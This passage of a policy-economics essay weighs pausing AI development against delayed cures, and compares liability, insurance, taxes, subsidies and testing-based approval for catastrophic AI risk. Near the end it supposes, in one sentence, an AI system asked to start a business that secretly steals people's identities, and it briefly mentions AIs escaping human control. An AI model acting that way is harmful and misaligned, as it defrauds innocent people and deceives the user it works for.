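| AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.35 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
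| AI would prevent every death, but each patient would gain 10 years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.18 points |
| AI would prevent every death, and the pause lasts ten years | 6.8 points |

If AI saved only a tenth of those lives, removing a 1-in-1,400 chance of extinction would make a pause worthwhile. The fourth row applies if AI cures diseases but people still grow old. If it also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old and a child would both gain centuries, and it would be reasonable to count every death equally.

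If cures always reach patients five years after the AI that discovers them, a one-year pause in AI development still delays them by a year, so slow drug trials do not by themselves weaken Barnett's argument. The pause causes fewer deaths if hospitals and regulators already have more new drugs than they can test, or if researchers can keep using existing models during it.

Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year one. If the first year removed ten percentage points of risk, the next nine would remove another ten, an average of 1.1 points a year. That is still more than 0.7 points, although the last few years would probably each remove less than that. But Barnett puts the total risk at little more than 10 percent, and on that estimate a pause could not remove 20 points.

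The break-even point also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year and should accept a pause that removes 0.07 percentage points of risk. For a patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year, a pause would have to remove all of Barnett's 10 percent risk. Kokotajlo thought his estimate justified a pause even for an elderly relative with cancer. That holds if the relative's chance of dying that year is roughly 10 percent, but not if it is 50 percent.

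### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if

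(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97 percent.

This limit assumes that a year of life centuries from now is worth as much as one next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the same assumptions give a limit of 44 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent even without discounting.

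In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows the optimal delays under his formula, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none | none | 20 years | 54% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
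| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. For a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting the future at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 8 months to about two and a half years. If life after AI would be much better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry.

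But the model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the actual 0.7 percent. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young, and their risk of dying comes mainly later. With a death rate of 0.7 percent, his formula gives an optimal wait of 12 years instead of 8 months in the example just given, with launch when the risk has fallen to 5.6 percent instead of 19 percent. The best wait is somewhat shorter than 12 years, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

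In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because he expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study a finished system. He also finds that people should decide when to launch based on the results of safety tests instead of fixing a date in advance. If medicine found a way to slow ageing without AGI, it could make sense to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years.

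A pause might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, so each generation of leaders would postpone the launch again. For people who would otherwise live 1,400 years, a permanent ban is nearly as bad as extinction. A 1 percent chance that a one-year pause never ends would add almost one percentage point to Barnett's 0.7.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom stressed in earlier work. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but many people want things besides a longer life for themselves, such as a world for their grandchildren. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of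 the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in his model could also be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a technology certain to kill 97 percent of people would be worth developing under the first calculation, as long as the rest lived another 1,400 years. Bostrom has told critics that the calculation was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because it ignores how gains and losses are distributed. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he set aside an analysis from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival and may never write it.

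### Dangers that AI might reduce

People who wait for AI remain exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. AI could lower these risks by helping to detect new diseases and design vaccines, though it could also help terrorists. If it lowers them on balance, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason to avoid delay.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk, which accrues with time, from transition risk, which accrues with progress. A world with nuclear weapons runs some state risk every year it keeps them. Developing a technology with unknown consequences creates a transition risk.

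Faster progress reduces state risk if later technology is safer. Suppose the world must pass through a period in which it has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself each year. If the period lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent, and if it lasts 25 years, about 2.5 percent. A world that stopped developing partway through would face that 0.1 percent risk every year and eventually be destroyed. But if technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may only bring it sooner.

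Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect safety to improve. As in Jones's models, richer people value survival more relative to consumption, so they spend more on safety. Risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, as pollution has in many countries.

The benefit of speed in their numerical example is small. The yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A single year of delay would therefore lower it by about 0.07 points, a tenth of Barnett's figure for deaths.

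Transition risk may not depend on speed. If each of ten experiments has a 1 percent chance of ending the world, doing them all in one year is as dangerous as doing them over ten years. Faster progress is more dangerous if researchers need time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. It is less dangerous if one safety measure, such as testing sewage for new viruses, can cover many experiments at once.

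When progress creates both state risk and transition risk, an intermediate speed can be safest. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1 percent a year until it completes a set of advances. The transition risk from those advances is 10 percent if they take one year, 1 percent if they take ten years and 0.1 percent if they take a hundred. The total risk is then about 10 percent for one year, 2 percent for ten years and 10 percent for a hundred.

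In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A positive growth rate rules out stopping forever, but not slowing down. In the example, a world on course to finish in one year should go at a tenth of the speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business blog, nonetheless takes the revised paper as an argument against slowing down.

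Their results also apply less directly to a pause in AI alone, because they are about speeding up all technology together. A government could slow the most dangerous AI research and still pay for vaccines, and they accept that this kind of targeted approach may reduce risk more than changing the overall speed. They also assume governments respond sensibly to danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered.

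Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off danger of deploying AGI against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. In the model, humanity should deploy when the other dangers of waiting another year would lower the chance of success at least as much as that year's safety research would raise it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish developers who value their own survival would accept a higher risk.

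### What customers would give up

Delay also harms AI companies' customers, although most can recover. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what these customers would lose if a regulator limited the monthly risk of catastrophe but allowed no stage of development to be delayed by more than a year.

In one plan, a company uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year. By the end of that year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers get no service for 30 months and full service after that. Over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

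As in Gan's racing model, these numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's scenario and are not estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The 8 percent assumes that such research is 69 percent as productive as in Gan's main scenario. If the regulator could be sure it was fully as productive, another plan would also leave a risk of 8 percent, but customers would lose only 4.1 percent. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would have to wait four years under the first plan, so their loss would rise to 43 percent.

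Gan does not adjust the 13 percent for customers' chances of surviving to use the services. With the adjustment, customers can expect about 80 percent of the full five-year value under the first plan and at most about 30 percent at full speed. So even customers who cared only about AI services would prefer the first plan if they believed the scenario.

They might still prefer it if the risk were much lower. In some surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent. If every danger in the scenario shrank in proportion, the plan would cut the risk from 5 to about 0.3 percent. This reduction is nearly seven times what Barnett requires for a one-year delay.

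One rule slows development by reserving computing power for customers and safety research. If that research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer using dangerous models.

### Whether it matters that nobody is left

If a delay causes 56 million deaths, nearly eight billion people and their descendants can still benefit from the cures when they come, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit. How much this difference matters depends on why extinction is bad.

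For someone who counts only the lifespans of people now alive, extinction is eight billion deaths, or about 143 times as bad as losing 56 million people, and the 0.7 percent break-even already counts that loss in full. Barnett comes close to this position. He thinks morality may give special weight to one's family and friends, and he does not want to sacrifice them for a slightly better chance of preserving the species. He also thinks that AIs that escaped human control would probably matter morally, so human extinction might still leave beings whose lives have value.

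Giving priority to the worst off usually favours a shorter delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. But someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would put the young first and accept a longer delay. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

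People can also want humanity to continue even if they give no weight to future people's interests. If everyone now alive cared about humanity's survival as much as their own, extinction would be twice as bad for them, and the break-even would fall to 0.35 points. The belief that killing is worse than failing to save is another reason for caution, but it would also apply to a disaster that killed a million people.

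The difference is decisive for someone who counts future people as much as those alive now. With the trillion future people assumed earlier, extinction is 126 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, so preventing 56 million deaths justifies raising the risk of extinction by less than 0.006 percentage points. The main reason to hurry is then that AI might prevent extinction from another cause. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this standpoint, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

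The table applies these views to a system that would have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction if launched today. In this example, safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year. The first two rows count only people now alive. The last row counts only humanity's long-term survival, with other dangers posing a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year until AI removes them.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
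|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.7% of people die (the actual rate) | 5.6% | 12 years |
| 0.1% risk of another extinction | 0.9% | 29 years |

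## Why two distortions need two corrections

Delaying AI to make it safer has a serious drawback, because customers have to wait too. Other precautions cost the developer money but barely burden its customers. A company can hire more people to test a model, protect its weights better from thieves, or spend more on research into controlling AI. In those cases, the benefits of AI are no reason to accept the risk, and premise 3 of the netting argument, that benefit and risk attach to the same decision, is false.

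### How much AI, and how carefully

Economists who study accidents distinguish how much people do something from how carefully they do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates this with driving. The number of miles someone drives is their activity level, and their caution on each mile is their care level. In AI, the activity is development, and care is safety effort, meaning the money or computing power a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of catastrophe.

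The earlier formula for a single decision included only the amount of development, *x*. Suppose the company also spends *e* dollars on safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but leaves the benefits unchanged. Its payoff is then

*sB*(*x*) − *rp*(*x*, *e*)*L* − *c*(*x*) − *e*,

and the payoff to society is

*B*(*x*) − *p*(*x*, *e*)*L* − *c*(*x*) − *e*.

If one more dollar of safety effort lowers the probability of catastrophe by *k*, society saves *kL* and the company saves *rkL*. The company stops spending when *rkL* falls to one dollar, but it would be better for society if it continued until *kL* falls to one dollar. Neither condition includes the benefit *B* or the captured share *s*, so a benefit to other people, however large, does not correct the company's choice of *e*.

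Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. At the earlier valuation of $8 quadrillion, it saves the world $8 billion in expected losses. A company worth $1.5 trillion that counts only its own destruction saves $1.5 million, so it skips the measure. It would do so whether its product brought other people $9 billion or $900 billion. Such a company turns down any safety measure that saves the world less than about $5,000 for each dollar spent.

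More safety effort can also make more development worthwhile. In the earlier five-step example, the world gained most if the company stopped after the third step, a total of $142 trillion before costs. If safety research removed three quarters of the risk at every step, the fourth step would be worthwhile too, and the gain would rise to $165 trillion. People who want more AI therefore have a reason to want more safety research.

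Some precautions reduce the benefits of AI. A model that refuses all questions about viruses will turn away doctors as well as terrorists, and a month of extra testing delays the product for everyone. Suppose a product is worth $100 billion a year to the world, and its developer collects 10 percent of that. A month's delay costs the world $8.3 billion and the developer $830 million. The table shows how much extinction risk the delay would have to remove for the developer to choose to wait.

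| Policy | Reduction in risk that makes the developer wait a month |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,800 |
| The government pays the developer for all the benefits to others | 1 in 180 |
| The government charges the developer for all the risk to others | 1 in 9.6 million |
| Both | 1 in 960,000 |

Only the last row matches what a social planner would choose. Without any policy, the developer waits only if the safety gain is more than 500 times what would justify waiting. A subsidy alone makes this ten times worse, because the developer then loses more from each month of delay. A risk charge alone makes the developer ten times too cautious.

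Developers do have a commercial reason for some safety work. Trout points out that it is hard to separate safety from product quality. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a company that fixed this would win business. But lowering the chance of a rare catastrophe wins a company few customers, so competition gives it little reason to spend money on doing that.

### Safety research helps rivals too

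Safety research also has spillovers. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and one of them could spend $10 billion to find a method that lowers the extinction risk from each model by one in a million. The method would save the world about $24 billion. But if the government charged each company for the full risk of its own model, the company that found the method would save only $8 billion in charges, so it would not look for it. Even a perfect charge for risk leaves companies doing too little safety research, unless they can sell the results to their rivals.

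Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects this problem to be worst for exploratory research. Developers have improved established methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, because those methods also make their products better. But many experts think that more capable AI will need quite different methods. Finding them would be expensive upfront, and competitors could then copy the results.

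Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said safety research deserved more priority than it was getting. Fewer chose "much more" when the question listed biased AI among the examples of safety research. Trout takes this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The survey is weak evidence, since experts in most fields would probably like to see more research in their own field.

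### One instrument for each target

The economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many policy instruments. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature can't also control its humidity.

The number of policy instruments needed depends more on the number of decisions that need correcting than on the number of externalities. One tax or subsidy on hives can account for both the orchard's gain and the pickers' stings, but the beekeeper's dye factory needs a separate one. An AI developer decides both how much to develop and how much to spend on safety, so a single tax or subsidy on development will generally leave at least one of those decisions wrong.

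Climate policy addresses a similar pair of problems, since companies pollute too much and invent too little clean technology. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2005), in *A tale of two market failures*, argue that the combination calls for a portfolio of policies that both reduces emissions and supports new technology. An article in the environmental magazine Grist states the principle as "two market failures require the use of two policy instruments", and reports that studies have repeatedly found carbon pricing combined with research support more cost-effective than either policy alone.

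Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with subsidies for clean research. A government that used only the tax would have to set it higher to steer inventors as well as reduce pollution, and the higher tax would do unnecessary harm to current production. In a comment on an earlier version, also titled *The environment and directed technical change*, Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) object that the model's numerical results don't support the paper's optimistic conclusions about ambitious climate policy. That objection affects the right size of the tax and subsidy more than the reason for having both.

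The comparison with AI is imperfect. Subsidising clean technology reduces the damage because it replaces the polluting kind, but a general subsidy for AI research would speed up development of the same models that create the risk. A subsidy for safety research, or for uses of AI that add little danger, would be closer to a subsidy for solar panels.

### When the government can make only one correction

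The case for two instruments depends on both being available. If a government can charge developers for risk but can't pay them for the benefits to others, the charge alone may do harm. This follows from the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one distortion in an economy can't be removed, removing another may make people worse off.

Suppose a project would be worth $100 billion to the world, and its developer would collect $10 billion of that. The research costs $2 billion, and the project adds a 1-in-200,000 risk of extinction, which is an expected loss of $40 billion. The developer could halve that risk by spending another $1 billion.

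| Policy | Does the project go ahead? | Does the developer halve the risk? | World's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | $58 billion |
| Charge the developer for the expected loss | No | – | 0 |
| Make the same charge, but pay the developer $90 billion for the benefits to others | Yes | Yes | $77 billion |
| Require the safety measure and charge nothing | Yes | Yes | $77 billion |

The charge alone is the worst policy in the table. Even with the safety measure, the developer would owe $20 billion, far more than it earns, so it cancels a project that would do much more good than harm. The netting argument is correct that this is a mistake. But leaving the developer alone because the $90 billion in benefits to others exceeds the $40 billion in risk to them wastes $19 billion. A fixed subsidy of $50 billion, the difference between the two, would waste the same amount, because the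 developer would receive it even without taking the safety measure.

The payment in the third row could be much smaller. The developer would go ahead with the safety measure for anything above $13 billion, as long as the payment didn't shrink when the risk fell. The approach in the fourth row costs the government almost nothing, but it requires officials to know which measure halves the risk, while a charge leaves the developer to find out.

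A government may also fail to pay for benefits because it can't measure them. Critics of charging for externalities argue that officials will price the harms they can see and ignore larger benefits they can't. For example, a victim can report exactly how much a criminal stole from their bank account with a chatbot's help, but nobody may ever know if the chatbot talked a thousand people out of bad investments.

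Defenders reply that this shows such a charge could do harm, but not that it usually would. Unmeasured effects can be bad as well as good, and many of AI's benefits are easy to see because they come as new products. The critics answer that people can infer little from the visible benefits about the size of the rest. If AI changes the result of an election, people won't agree whether that was a benefit or a harm.

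Measurement may be biased in the opposite direction for catastrophic risk, however. Economists can survey users about what chatbots are worth to them, and companies publish their revenue, but nobody has a reliable way to measure a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A government that priced only what it could measure might subsidise AI and charge nothing for the catastrophic risk.

### Whether courts should give credit for benefits

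Courts already deal with activities that help some outsiders and hurt others. Under a negligence rule, someone who causes an accident pays for the harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful.

Courts applying negligence law largely ignore how much of an activity people do. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally won't ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Careful drivers therefore pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, which effectively subsidizes driving.

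That subsidy can be useful if the activity also benefits outsiders. The legal scholar Keith Hylton has argued that strict liability suits activities whose risks to outsiders far exceed their benefits to outsiders, and that negligence suits activities where the two are closer. Courts don't make people pay for every remote consequence of their actions, and Israel Gilead and Michael Green argue in *Positive Externalities and the Economics of Proximate Cause* (2017) that such limits can partly make up for benefits that people provide without payment.

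Hylton's test resembles the netting argument, but under negligence, a developer whose benefits offset its risk would still have to take reasonable care. An ideal negligence rule would produce the same result as the last row of the table above. The developer would spend $1 billion to avoid being found careless and would owe nothing for the remaining $20 billion of risk.

Real courts would probably fall short of this. Weil expects them to ask only whether a company used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a system at all given current knowledge. A victim would also have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when developers don't know how to make their systems safe. Negligence liability therefore gives companies little reason to do the exploratory safety research that could produce better precautions.

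### Paying for disasters that did not happen

Weil would replace negligence with strict liability for certain harms from advanced AI. An ordinary lawsuit is useless after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion, roughly the value US regulators would put on a thousand lives.

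Weil's solution is to make companies pay for large risks when they cause smaller accidents. Suppose an AI system does some limited damage, and a jury concludes that its release could have ended much worse. The jury puts the probability of a disaster with a million deaths at 0.01 percent, and the probability of human extinction at 0.0001 percent. At $1 million a life, those risks had expected costs of $100 million and $8 billion. The company would pay punitive damages for them, on top of compensation for the harm it did.

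The damages also have to make up for the times when no small accident occurs. If a system this dangerous had only a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit, the punitive damages would have to be $81 billion for the company to expect to pay $8.1 billion. At 1 percent, they would have to be $810 billion, which few companies could pay.

The proposal therefore works best for dangers that give plenty of warning. Weil accepts this limit in the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. He also recognizes that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the risk of a large one, so he would set the highest punitive damages where precautions against small accidents would also help prevent the catastrophe.

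American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks that judges could adopt strict liability for AI themselves, as they have for other abnormally dangerous activities, but that the new kind of punitive damages is more likely to come from legislation. He helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island for cases where no human user is at fault. Under that bill, if a user asked an AI system to start a profitable business and it secretly stole people's identities, the developer would have to compensate the victims.

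Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous systems. A developer that thinks AI is harmless won't worry about being sued, but it could not release a system until it had persuaded an insurer to cover that system. Weil considers this a good test of whether a system's expected benefits to society exceed its expected costs.

Insurance is a good test only if the developer collects most of the benefits. An insurer charges for the whole risk, while the developer can pay only from the part of the benefit it keeps. In the example above, the premium would be at least $20 billion, so the developer would cancel a project worth $77 billion to the world.

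Weil replies to such worries that if AI is as promising as its supporters think, companies will still want to invest after paying for its risks. That is true of the $100 billion project if its risk is below 1 in a million, because its developer could then pay the full charge out of its $8 billion profit, or if cheap precautions could bring the risk below that level. But the world as a whole should accept a risk of up to about 1 in 82,000, so full liability would stop worthwhile projects whose risk falls between those two figures.

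Trout proposes a different insurance requirement, limited to catastrophic risks. It would encourage the few leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Each company's safety research would then reduce the losses they all share, so the insurer would have a reason to pay for research that no company would fund alone. But Trout doubts that the insurer would fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its members' existing products, and still sees a need for public grants.

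Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for the damage. Trout therefore wants to bar each developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would then be judging its own risk.

### Taxing size or taxing danger

Taxes don't depend on a small accident happening first. A government could tax computing power, electricity, profits or the sale of AI services, all of which are easier to measure than catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen add that companies already have accountants who know how to pay taxes, and that the US Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority.

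But a tax on one of these substitutes treats careful and careless companies alike. If every company that trains a large model owes $1 billion, none of them can lower its tax by making its model safer. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, says on AXRP that every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers. He would rather tax misalignment than AI, and sees liability as a way to do that.

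Faivre and Cen's own design could partly solve this problem. They suggest tax credits for companies that meet safety standards, which would give the government a second instrument within the same tax. The tax would discourage development, and the credit would reward safety effort. They warn that companies may learn to satisfy the standard without reducing the harm. They also argue that if the harm is hard to reverse, the tax should apply early, to the developer instead of its customers. For example, harm is hard to reverse once a powerful model without safeguards becomes freely available.

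A tax can be useful even at the wrong rate, because the government can spend the revenue on safety. For 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the centre that develops AI standards. A 0.1 percent tax on Anthropic's recent revenue of $17 billion a quarter would raise $68 million a year.

### Permission after testing

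Taxes and liability both work less well when developers and the government disagree about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic than society and can test a system on a limited number of users before releasing it to everyone.

Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 billion. The regulator expects it to do $150 billion of harm, but the developer expects only $50 billion. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it will release the system, because it expects a profit of $50 billion. The regulator expects the release to leave society $50 billion worse off.

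The regulator could instead charge a $150 billion tax in advance, which would stop the release. But a tax doesn't work as well for the test. An optimistic developer expects good results that will let it sell the system widely, so it values the test more than the regulator does and wants to include too many people. The right tax would depend on how optimistic the developer is, and if the regulator asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

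Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can avoid this problem by limiting the number of users directly. The regulator allows a test of the right size, then approves the system for everyone or withdraws it based on the results. If the danger is small enough from the start, it allows full release without a test. This policy gives the best result in the model without requiring the regulator to know what the developer believes. It follows the same principle as the speed limits of Koh and Sanguanmoo, and it still works when a company could not pay for the damage.

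Some companies already test this way voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about its dangers before a wider release.

However, the model includes only the uncaptured risk. Its developer is a monopolist that charges each household exactly what that household expects the system to be worth, so there are no uncaptured benefits. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore can't show how well approval works when people other than the developer receive most of the value.

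Approval may have an advantage over full liability in that case. The regulator can compare the whole benefit with the whole risk, and a developer with an approved system owes nothing for the risk that remains. The $100 billion project could go ahead with its safety measure, as in the last row of the table. Approval wouldn't make up the loss on a project that would earn its developer less than the research costs, so there would still be a reason to subsidise some research.

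It also requires a test that is informative and safe. If people can't reverse a release, the test loses its value in this model, and the regulator should simply allow or forbid the system. Weil adds that regulators may be unable to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and that companies have less reason to keep improving safety once they have approval.

Weil thinks disagreement about AI's dangers favours liability, because a legislature doesn't have to settle how dangerous AI is before it makes companies pay for harm. Guerreiro and colleagues think the same disagreement favours approval, because a company that doesn't believe in the danger won't expect to pay. Weil's insurance requirement reduces this conflict by replacing the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. But it helps only if insurers judge catastrophic risk better than regulators do, and insurers have no record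 of past AI catastrophes to base a premium on.

### Paying for what is missing

Governments can also pay for safety research directly. In the example of the three companies, a public grant that covered the $10 billion cost would give the world a method worth $24 billion. A prize of slightly more than $10 billion would achieve the same if the companies could afford to do the research before being paid. A grant suits exploratory work that may lead nowhere. A prize is better when the government can recognise a solution but doesn't know who will find it, and the government pays nothing if nobody succeeds.

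The same approach could correct for uncaptured benefits without speeding up every kind of AI. If patients gain far more from a new drug than its inventor earns, the government can offer to pay more for drugs that work. A company could then earn that money by using an existing AI model well, and would have no special reason to train a more dangerous one. General subsidies for larger models would fund the risk along with the benefit.

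Such payments are also easier to fund than charges are to collect, since a government can usually afford a prize, while a company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay the damages. The government still has to decide which benefits are worth paying for, and for many spillovers, such as an idea that helps a later inventor, there is no record of who benefited.

### Whether governments would choose better

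All of these instruments depend on a government wanting to correct the distortions. Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that governments will want to, because they have externalities too. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries, and many can't vote because they haven't been born. For the same reasons, politicians have run up debts for future taxpayers and subsidised fossil fuels. Tabarrok expects them to treat AI the same way, restricting civilian uses to protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders, while racing other countries to build military AI.

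Tabarrok's main example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, a powerful law that environmentalists won in 1970. Its paperwork now delays clean energy, while some oil and gas projects are exempt. He fears that people who campaign for AI safety will similarly create powers that others use for different purposes. When Sam Altman testified before the US Senate in 2023, one senator quoted his warning about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs.

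One commenter, David Mathers, objected that a government can restrict AI companies whether or not it builds military AI, and that slowing commercial research would probably slow military research too. Another, tlevin, argued that Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate badly by default. To show that campaigning for a specific rule does harm, tlevin said, Tabarrok would have to explain why AI rules would resemble the environmental law more than successes such as the bans on leaded petrol and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A third, Mjreard, pointed to Germany's support for solar research in the early 2000s, which helped the climate even though German energy policy as a whole was poor.

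Tabarrok accepted part of this last point but maintained that even specific campaigns have risks, because the fear they spread can also support bad policies.

A selfish government would still be less biased than a selfish company. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a government that cared only about Americans would count about 4 percent of the lives lost in an extinction. The company in the earlier examples counts 0.02 percent of the loss. If Americans received a quarter of AI's benefits, their government would give those benefits about six times too much weight relative to the risk, compared with about 500 times for the company. The government's bias would be larger if its leaders ignored everything after the next election.

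That government would also ignore most of the people abroad whom a delay would harm, as Barnett has pointed out. It might therefore restrict AI too much when delay would harm foreigners, and too little when a catastrophe would harm them. Tabarrok's objection is strongest against approval systems, in which officials decide whether to allow each model. Liability leaves more of those decisions to companies, insurers and juries, but the kind of legislature Tabarrok distrusts would probably still have to approve the punitive damages Weil wants.
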